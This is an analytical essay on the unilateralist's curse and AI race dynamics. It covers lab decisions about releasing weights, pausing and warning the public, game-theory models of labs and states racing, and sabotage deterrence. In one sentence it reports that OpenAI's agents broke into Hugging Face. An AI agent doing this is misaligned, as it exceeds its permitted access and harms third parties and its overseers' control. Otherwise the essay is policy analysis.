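Requiring unanimity almost eliminates the harmful step, but it also blocks the good one more than half the time, and larger groups block it more often. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a fund in which nine managers like a proposal and the tenth stops it. If all ten had to agree and made errors of the size assumed here, they would approve a proposal worth +1 only 17.8% of the time. A treaty that needs every signatory to ratify it has the same weakness.

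The curse is therefore a poor argument for waiting until everyone agrees. Suppose good and harmful steps are equally common and equally large. Letting anyone act then has the same average result as requiring unanimity, and both do worse than letting one randomly chosen person decide. A majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

Requiring unanimity works better than requiring a majority once a harmful step does about 18 times as much harm as a good step does good, assuming people are as likely to misjudge each step as in the table. Human extinction would presumably reach that ratio, but most bad decisions about AI would not.

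### What a careful person could do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who could take or block a step alone, and who want what is best for everyone, should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They don't have to change their minds about whether the step is a good idea.

The five lab heads could start by sharing what they know. If they averaged their estimates, they would take a step worth −1 in 1.3% of cases and a step worth +1 in 98.7%, which is slightly better than voting. But the people able to act may not know about one another, and they often still disagree after thorough discussion. Sometimes they disagree about whether to share information at all, as when scientists find out how to make a virus more dangerous and have to decide whom to tell.

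Someone who cannot consult the others can still ask what their inaction implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers n scientists deciding whether to write a paper that may be dangerous. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's impression of it is right with probability p. A scientist with a favourable impression knows her choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper. If the others simply follow their impressions, they must all have judged it harmful. The probability that the paper is good is then

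1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n−2))

If five scientists are each right 75% of the time, one who favours writing a paper and assumes the other four oppose it should put her chance of being right at 1 in 28 and keep quiet. But if all five reason like this, nobody writes a paper, and nobody can learn what the others think from their silence. They can avoid this if each scientist with a favourable impression writes with some fixed probability, which is about 15% for a group of 15. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all 15 follow their impressions and less than 2% if they hold a majority vote. Reasoning about the others' silence therefore helps, but much less than talking to them.

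Some people do seem to reason this way. The post cites a 2003 analysis of US federal auctions, in which Hendricks and colleagues found that firms bid much as the theory recommends. However, those firms could learn from many auctions, whereas few people get to practise decisions about releasing dangerous technology.

A simpler rule is to act only if one's estimate is above a threshold. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, if the true values of possible steps are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. It also reduces the chance that somebody takes a step worth +1 from 99.9% to 93.8%. The lab head could not follow this rule exactly, since she doesn't know how many others are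 able to act and can't measure the value of publishing a model on this scale. She could still demand a much better case for publishing if several rivals have a similar model and none of them has published.

A person who could act alone could also hand over the decision. Even an absurd rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, reduces the risk to one person's 15.9%. Laws and customs do this more sensibly by giving the decision to an official or a legislature. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks. But when a step affects the whole world, national laws only move the problem from individuals to countries, because the country with the highest opinion of the step is the most likely to allow it.

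Where no suitable institution exists, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those who could act hold a vote, or imagine one if they can't communicate. They leave open who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act might exclude people who never built the means to act only because they thought the step was wrong. This is a serious problem for a vote among frontier labs, because people who think nobody should build superintelligence rarely run such labs. Including everybody affected would correct for that, but outsiders may lack information that insiders cannot safely give them. It is also unclear whether to count a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

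### Galileo, Ellsberg and the historical record

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, because much of what we now consider progress began with people acting against the wishes of their contemporaries. In their 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, they called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

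Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations. People may remember the successes better because those were more spectacular, even if failures were more common. Past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful correction. Or humanity may have been lucky. They point out that all those decisions, though spread over centuries, may amount to one big bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well, which would make luck a more plausible explanation.

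The explanations have different consequences for someone deciding today. If people were lucky, she should adopt the principle now. If people deferred too much and still do, the principle could make things worse. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people's instinct to go along with a group may already correct for the curse, in which case deliberately conforming as well would overcorrect.

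The best-known modern counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers in 1971. These secret documents showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among these people, he would have kept the documents secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public, who might well have wanted to know. This would justify his leak, but it makes the principle much less definite, because a would-be leaker can often think of some public that would agree with him. A better reason for discounting his colleagues' opinions is that many of them had helped run the war and the papers would embarrass them. In the model, everyone is trying to judge the common good, but his colleagues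 may not have been.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein makes the broader objection that people already have strong reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends, the instinct to conform, and punishments ranging from a lost promotion to execution. He thinks a general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere, and that anyone who wants to stop something should explain the specific harm. His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov is an odd choice, because he refused to pass on an alarm that might have led to a nuclear attack, which supports giving several people a veto over irreversible steps.

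Readers of Hornbein's post disagreed about whether the past is a good guide. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had done nothing, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas a new technology might now end human history. Another replied that people in every age could have made that claim. But the second reader's evidence is weaker than it looks, because only people whose ancestors survived can review the record.

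Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society usually copes with the curse. A researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think are worthless, because the market gets rid of the bad ones cheaply. He expects the curse to matter where these protections are missing: when the danger is a rare but enormous disaster, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new. He wrote that future AI would meet all three conditions.

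Governments have since done a little to regulate AI. American officials, for example, delayed GPT-5.6. But Armstrong's molecule has to pass years of trials before anyone can sell it, and most of the world does not yet have a comparable process for AI models.

Hornbein is right that pressures already exist, but for AI they don't all discourage people from acting alone. An employee who wants to warn the public may lose his career, so he is probably too cautious already. Customers and investors reward a lab for releasing a model, so its head is probably not cautious enough. A principle that made both hesitate by the same amount would correct the lab head's mistake but worsen the employee's.

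### Shared errors and selfish motives

All these figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. Researchers at frontier labs often studied at the same universities, read the same papers and worked for the same few companies, so they may well be wrong together. Suppose part of each person's error is common to the whole group. The figures for a harmful step (V = −1) and five people then change as follows:

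| Correlation between two people's errors | Any one may act | Majority vote | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

When people's errors are correlated, the unilateralist's curse is weaker because there are fewer independent chances for someone to be far too optimistic. But correlation also makes voting much less useful, since asking five people who always make the same mistake is no better than asking one.

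One of Hornbein's readers illustrates this with a population where 90% take their opinions from one guru. Acting on the guru's advice looks like following the majority, though only one person has thought about it. If the other 10% come from many different traditions and all think the guru is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence. The same reader recommends forming opinions independently and then acting on the combined result: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This is nearly the same advice as Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, and the guru example shows why the independent thinking matters. A lab head who wants a useful second opinion should ask somebody who disagrees with her about other things.

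A shared bias is worse than a shared random error. If all five people overestimate the value of every step by 1, a step worth −1 looks neutral to them on average. Someone takes it 96.9% of the time if any one of them can act alone, and even a majority vote approves it half the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that this isn't really the unilateralist's curse, because the same optimism could mislead a single person too. Shared bias is still a reason to include people from outside the industry.

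Selfishness has much the same effect. If a lab expects a private gain as large as the harm to everyone else, it will take the harmful step half the time even if its estimate of the harm is unbiased. The principle of conformity cannot help much here because it is meant for people who want what is best for everyone. If four labs follow it and a fifth ignores it, the fifth makes the decision. A lab may also have selfish reasons to race even when it agrees that racing is dangerous.

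Some labs race to build advanced AI for what they consider unselfish reasons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to developers who each believe they are the safest and therefore try to be first. The curse only partly fits this case, because the original model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. These developers disagree mainly about how safe each of them is, and each may be overestimating its own precautions.

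Conformity can also help the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who each believe they are doing good and whose cartel lasts longer because none will break with the others. If the leading labs found evidence that their models were dangerous and most preferred to keep it quiet, a norm of deferring to one another would protect the labs at everyone else's expense.

### Releasing a model

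Publishing a model's weights closely fits the unilateralist's curse, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. In July 2026 Amodei wrote for Anthropic that developers cannot withdraw weights after releasing them and have great difficulty preventing misuse. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter defending such releases, agrees that they put a model beyond its developer's control. The two sides disagree about the value of releasing weights. Supporters think defenders need the same tools as attackers, while Amodei worries that someone could turn a virus into a weapon much faster than others could produce a vaccine.

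An early case came in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Connor Leahy, then a student, tried to copy the model and planned to publish his copy. He changed his mind, and explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might make it easier for someone to build a stronger one. But while OpenAI was still withholding the model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a copy made at Brown University, which they described in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI released the original later that year, and noted in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that other developers had released larger models in the meantime. No disaster followed, so the Brown group may have been right about the risk, but if they had been wrong, Leahy's restraint would not have prevented the harm.

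More capable models now pose the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the alarm in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release such a model.

Amodei wants compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, including those with open weights. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, he is asking developers to defer to an institution. He accepts that China would have to take part, since otherwise the most permissive country would decide for everyone.

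Holding back a model can be worthwhile even if somebody else will soon publish something similar, because a delay of even a few months would give people time to repair the software that the model could attack. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, however, asks whether restricting one provider controls a dangerous ability or only decides who can get it easily, and argues that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos in April 2026 did not contain its abilities for long. One more release does little additional harm if an equivalent model is already public, but if none is, the lab head should take her rivals' restraint as evidence that she may have missed something.

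### Pausing

A lab that pauses its own work needs much less caution, because it bears most of the losses and can reverse the decision. Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder form of the unilateralist's curse still applies to reversible steps, because people waste effort undoing them and may not notice the damage in time. For instance, a company that has lost its lead may not get it back. But waiting for a majority of rival labs to approve a two-week pause would do very little good.

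A joint pause is different because any participant can spoil it. Suppose four labs must all agree to a pause worth +1. If each follows its own judgement, the pause goes ahead only 50.1% of the time. Under the principle of conformity, each lab should be slower to refuse. By symmetry with the earlier threshold, it should refuse only if it estimates the pause's value to be below −1. The pause then goes ahead 91.2% of the time, but the labs would also agree to a harmful pause worth −1 about 6% of the time.

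The unilateralist's curse, which people usually cite against those who act without permission, applies just as much here to the last lab refusing to pause. If three well-informed rivals are ready to stop, that lab should suspect that it is being too optimistic. An end date would make it easier for the lab to agree, because the four labs could let the pause lapse if it turned out to be unnecessary.

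None of this applies to a lab that refuses because it hopes to overtake the others.

### Publishing a warning

Nobody can take back a public warning, but the risk depends mostly on what it reveals. An employee who announces that his company ignores its own safety rules gives attackers very little they can use. If he also publishes how a model broke into a computer network, he may help someone repeat the attack.

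Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they have not published their methods. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, they say they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also urged everyone to move to newer standards. Because the two companies made their discoveries separately, others could probably do the same, and an early warning gives people time to prepare.

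Anthropic had also consulted outsiders about separate findings on lattice cryptography, a mathematical method used in some of the newer standards. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), the company shared the work privately with several cryptographers in November. When it published, a group of respected experts released an assessment that the findings did not break any deployed standard in practice. Knodel considers that assessment the important part, because a correct mathematical proof does not by itself establish what the result means for security.

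Consulting people adds a risk that the simple model leaves out, because everyone who learns a secret can reveal it. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a coded version of its title on 29 November. Somebody had decoded it by the next morning. The leak was harmless, but it could have been serious if Hoskinson had posted a working attack.

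For most employees with safety concerns, the larger danger is probably that they say nothing. Their colleagues work for the same company, often own stock in it, and may have approved the project that worries them, so an imagined vote among those colleagues would be as misleading as one among Ellsberg's colleagues. An employee can get better advice from a regulator or an independent evaluator, who can judge the evidence without making it public. If the warning contains nothing that would help an attacker, the employee has little reason to wait for anyone's agreement.

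## How rivals respond when one side moves alone

Suppose the lab head has one rival instead of three, and each has to choose between holding back and racing without knowing what the other will do. What she ends up with depends on both choices:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **She holds back** | a | c |
| **She races** | b | d |

Higher numbers are better for her, and the rival faces the same payoffs from the other side.

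If each side does better by racing, whether its rival races or holds back, both will race, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A side that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result of all.

If a exceeds b and d still exceeds c, the two are in an assurance game, and her best choice depends on what she expects. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. She can expect pa + (1 − p)c from holding back and pb + (1 − p)d from racing, so holding back pays if

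p > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c))

With a = 4, b = 3, c = 0 and d = 2, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds, so a 50% chance that the rival will hold back is too low.

She may change her mind about the payoffs as well as about the rival:

| | a | b | c | d | Chance she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| A race between two labs looks more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
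| Racing alone looks more dangerous too | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Starting payoffs, but each side quickly notices cheating | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 25% |

Verification helps her in two ways. Inspectors may raise her estimate of p. If they also find cheating early, she can start racing before she has lost much, which raises c. Early detection also reduces what the cheat gains from its head start, which lowers b.

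### How much danger, and how soon anyone notices

An experimental game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) shows how strongly the danger affects the threshold. In each round, two companies choose between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins a prize. Each unsafe step adds to the risk of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned.

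*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected payoffs. Two companies that always play safe get 59 each. If one always plays unsafe against a safe rival, it gets 121.6 unless it has a setback, and the safe company gets 5.4. Two unsafe companies get 68 each, again unless they have setbacks. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Risk of a setback for a company that always plays unsafe | Chance needed that the other plays safe |
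|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Playing unsafe is always better |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 19% |
| Above 92.1% | Playing safe is always better |

Caution is the better choice regardless of what the other company does only if the risk is enormous. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind leads people to take unsafe steps, so a leader who pulls further ahead may make the follower more reckless. Frontier language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so simulations with AI players may be a poor guide to how executives or governments would behave.

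In a real race, each side can also react to what the other has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models labs that agree to pace themselves and return to racing if they catch one cheating. No such agreement lasts if the danger is small compared with the gain from racing, however quickly the labs detect cheating, but one can last if the danger is great enough, however slowly they detect it. In between, an agreement can last only if the labs detect cheating soon enough. Publishing the capabilities of unreleased models speeds up detection. But racing together remains an equilibrium in all three cases, so even badly frightened labs can get stuck in a race if they expect one.

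### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what happens to safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains c as how quickly a team could develop the AI without precautions. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

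The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that the leader can afford

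s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it accepts 40%.

If μ is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
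| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the danger because the best two are then likely to be closer in skill. Enmity increases it because the second team will take greater risks to avoid losing. The danger is also greater when risk-taking matters more than skill. If μ is 3 instead of 1, so that teams differ more in skill, the risk of catastrophe for two fully informed teams with enmity of 1 falls from 67% to 30%.

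*Racing to the precipice* reports the surprising result that information makes a disaster more likely. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is slightly behind. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. But once teams know their own capabilities, revealing everyone's makes no difference in two rows and reduces the risk in the other two.

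This result doesn't rule out a benefit from publishing what unreleased models can do, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and can't bargain. They can use news about a rival only to adjust their own risks, whereas labs that have agreed to slow down can use it to enforce the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on their models' progress without agreeing on a limit, so for now they may be adding to the danger with no agreement for the figures to help enforce.

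### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

A government may race to build superintelligence even if it thinks doing so could destroy humanity. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

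People who want to race believe that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that if both beliefs are true, racing is dangerous in three ways.

The first danger is war. If an American project could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard when the project needs huge data centres. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies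 can't steal the research it needs to keep up.

The second danger is loss of control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves so fast that nobody can catch up, which is also when researchers have the least time to keep it under control. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

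Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so even poor inspections would give it enough assurance.

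The argument is persuasive about the danger, but the low threshold depends on c being only slightly worse than d. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would end its independence may set c far lower. If c is −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 86%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that d should be very low too, because a race would probably end in war or loss of control. That is plausible, but a government that trusts its own engineers and air defences won't accept it, and might also rate b above a.

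Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion in steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They begin with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and change them as they argue:

| Step in the argument | a | b | c | d | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
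| An advocate's view of the race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Racing is always better |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Racing is always better |
| Finishing first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the thresholds are illustrative. Still, the second row shows that convincing both sides that a race would be terrible doesn't get them out of a prisoner's dilemma if each still thinks it would gain by racing alone.

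The third row therefore matters a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country one step ahead in AI could dominate the country behind it. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and rivals can prevent that by stealing its models, training their own on its models' answers, or sabotaging its data centres. On a five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at level two or three, while keeping out a determined major power takes level five. But this argument also weakens the case for alarm about a rival, because if a small lead isn't decisive, c isn't so terrible and a careful country can accept being a little behind.

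Racing also limits how much safety research can help. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which achieves little if competition keeps the company from stopping when it finds that one is. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to finishing an AGI worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deploying costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both players suffer a loss of D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

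- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The difference between the two players' expected payoffs is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. If V is 100, I is 10, π is one half and D is 1,000, the first player expects −460 and the second −500, a difference of 40, so each would rather be first. If D is 10,000, they expect −4,960 and −5,000, and the difference is still 40. When D is 1,000, players deploy despite expecting to lose if V is between 20 and 1,020. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and a bigger catastrophe makes it wider.

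In the experimental game, by contrast, the setback hit only the careless company, which therefore had a reason to fear it. Tan would restore that reason by making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. He would also have the winner share the prize, since neither side needs to be first if both get half. In the example, players would wait until deployment benefited them jointly only if the loser received at least about 49.5% of the prize. Probably no one could make a country with overwhelming power hand over that share.

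The calculation is correct, but it compares being first with being second, and in both cases somebody deploys an equally dangerous AI. Neither player can reach the outcome in which both wait. Tan has in effect set p in the earlier table to zero, and racing is also the right choice in an assurance game if the other side is certain to race. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of being first. He explains that the players in that study had not yet started racing, whereas his already have.

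D also stops cancelling out if one side's AI is safer than the other's. The advantage of being first then becomes

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If the rival's chance of a safe result is 40% instead of 50%, the advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 140, or to 1,040 if D is 10,000. The people who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. A frightening accident could speed up a race by making everyone raise their estimate of D. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the leading labs called for a slower pace, which suggests that fear doesn't always have this effect.

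But the last term can also be negative. Suppose the first player waits, and the rival, no longer afraid of losing, spends longer on testing and reaches 60%. Waiting then leaves the first player better off by 60. Tan accepts that reliable inspections could have this effect while both sides are far from finishing. He expects the effect to end when one side is close to winning, because the other may see this and deploy whatever it has.

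### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring a race for AI dominance with the threat of sabotage. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, whether they fear that the rival will succeed or that it will lose control of its AI. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

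A state might escalate from spying on a rival lab's messages to secretly spoiling its training runs, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think the owner couldn't do much to prevent an attack. Putting a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

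Sabotage reduces b, the expected payoff from racing alone. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4, successfully racing alone is worth 6, and a ruined project is worth 0. If the chance of sabotage exceeds one third, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game without a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armies want exactly the abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, for much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman, which is that China would act before it was finished. They think deterrence would require governments to make their threats clear, build data centres away from cities, and eventually allow inspections so that nobody attacked an ordinary commercial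 service by mistake.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects would be safer than a race. Researchers could keep improving algorithms and chips without any large data centre to attack. If AI made projects much harder to hack, a rival could attack them only with missiles, and it might fire those because of a false report. The threat also has to be believable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless computer project. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

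Deterrence seems to depend on much the same beliefs as a treaty. A government will risk a war to stop superintelligence only if it takes superintelligence very seriously, and two governments that both take it that seriously should also be willing to talk about inspections. The threat could still be useful while they negotiate. Deterrence doesn't help the lab head, who can't lawfully sabotage her competitors.

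### If a less careful rival takes the lead

The strongest objection to these arguments for restraint is that a less careful rival may take the lead. This was Anthropic's reason for working at the frontier, and Tan's saviour premium measures how much this worry adds to the pressure to be first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to do so. They decline to say what a country should do if its opponent were certain to race.

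The lab head can also make her rival more careful without its agreement by giving it her safety research. In Tan's example, raising the rival's chance of a safe result from 40% to 50% removes the saviour premium. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a Soviet accident either. Sharing safety research removes the unselfish reason for racing, but the prize for winning remains.

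MIRI estimates that the United States leads China by six months, but that figure alone isn't enough to predict how fast the gap would close if American labs slowed down. Researchers would also need to compare the labs' best unreleased models, because a company that delays its releases looks further behind than it is, and to know how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from copying. An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese labs too if they have caught up mainly on abilities that American companies have shown in public. If they have caught up just as quickly on abilities that American companies kept secret, they could probably overtake the American labs.

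Evidence on China's intentions is thinner. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that its government is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost all of the story of such a race was constructed by people linked to the United States, and they fear that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is. This makes p higher than many American officials assume. But Rendall and colleagues are judging from China's public actions, and a Chinese company could overtake the American labs through ordinary competition even if its government never decides to race.

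The most useful evidence would be how China responds when the United States changes course. If an American push for superintelligence led Beijing to gather its best researchers in a secret project, that would support Katzke and Futerman's argument. If Chinese labs bought chips and trained models just as fast during an American slowdown, that would support the view that restraint loses the lead. OpenAI's two pauses were too short to show either response. American labs could learn more by working at 90% of full speed for six months, which would shorten their lead by about 18 days.

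## Whether each approach needs or makes enemies

In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, a majoritarian strategy ends with a movement defeating the factions that oppose it. If he was right, people who want agreement first will still have to defeat opponents. They often object that acting alone makes enemies, as Critch did about pivotal acts. Both claims may be true, but the enemies would differ. A movement to limit AI mostly threatens companies and investors who would lose money, while a lab or country that tries to win alone threatens everyone it might come to dominate.

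The movement's opponents have already organised. In August 2025 a network of campaign groups called Leading the Future started work with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour the AI industry and opposes those who don't, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025). But Brockman has also proposed, with Altman, that labs agree on limits to AI's abilities. People who fight a movement's laws may still help write an agreement, so a movement can have opponents without treating them as permanent enemies.

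### Whether people need someone to blame

The sociologist William Gamson came close to making the stronger claim that a movement cannot recruit anyone without an opponent. In *Talking Politics* (1992), based on conversations among small groups of working people, he argued that people act together when they share a "collective action frame". This is the belief that somebody is doing them an injustice, that they can change it, and that there is a "we" who suffer from it and a "they" who are responsible. Without a "they", the target remains an abstraction such as hunger or disease, and people tend to put up with it. But Gamson also warned against blaming a few villains and overlooking the conditions that shape their behavior.

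Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, names an opponent in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). He blames billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody for both the danger of extinction and people's anger about jobs, surveillance and data centres. This gives people a target, but it could lead to the mistake Gamson warned about. If a campaign forced Altman out of OpenAI, his successor would face the same competitors and investors.

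### Experiments with a common enemy

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on the idea that a shared enemy, which may be nature, a person or a group, increases cooperation.

In a 1994 experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, people played in groups of three. Each person could keep some money or contribute it to help the group, and earned more by keeping it. Some groups played alone, while others faced a rival group, and each side's contributions also cost the other side money. The incentives within the group were identical, but people contributed 54.7% of the time with a rival and 27.2% without one. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2009) found that competition greatly increased cooperation even when the groups changed every round, and that people earned more on average.

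However, Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, describe an experiment of their own in which a rival could have the opposite effect. The usual instructions compare the two groups' total contributions, so the rival seems to threaten the group as a whole. Weisel and Zultan kept the payoffs but told some players how much each rival's contribution would cost them personally:

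| How the instructions describe the rival | Contributions without a rival | Contributions with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to the group (players who tend to care about others) | 33% | 55% |
| A threat to each player | 61% | 31% |

The effect in the top row was small when Weisel and Zultan counted all players. They also ran a version in which only one group could harm the other, to find out whether people were responding to danger or to the chance of a fight. The wording changed how the threatened group behaved but not how the threatening group did.

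In a further experiment, half the groups chatted online before deciding. Groups that talked more about helping one another contributed more, but talk of harming or beating the rival was not linked to contributions. If this carries over to politics, a movement would gain more by telling members what they are defending together than how wicked AI executives are. The result also complicates McCoy's view that the people whom AI has hurt most will fight hardest. Someone who has lost her job may look after herself first, unless organisers persuade her that people like her are losing theirs too and that they can resist together.

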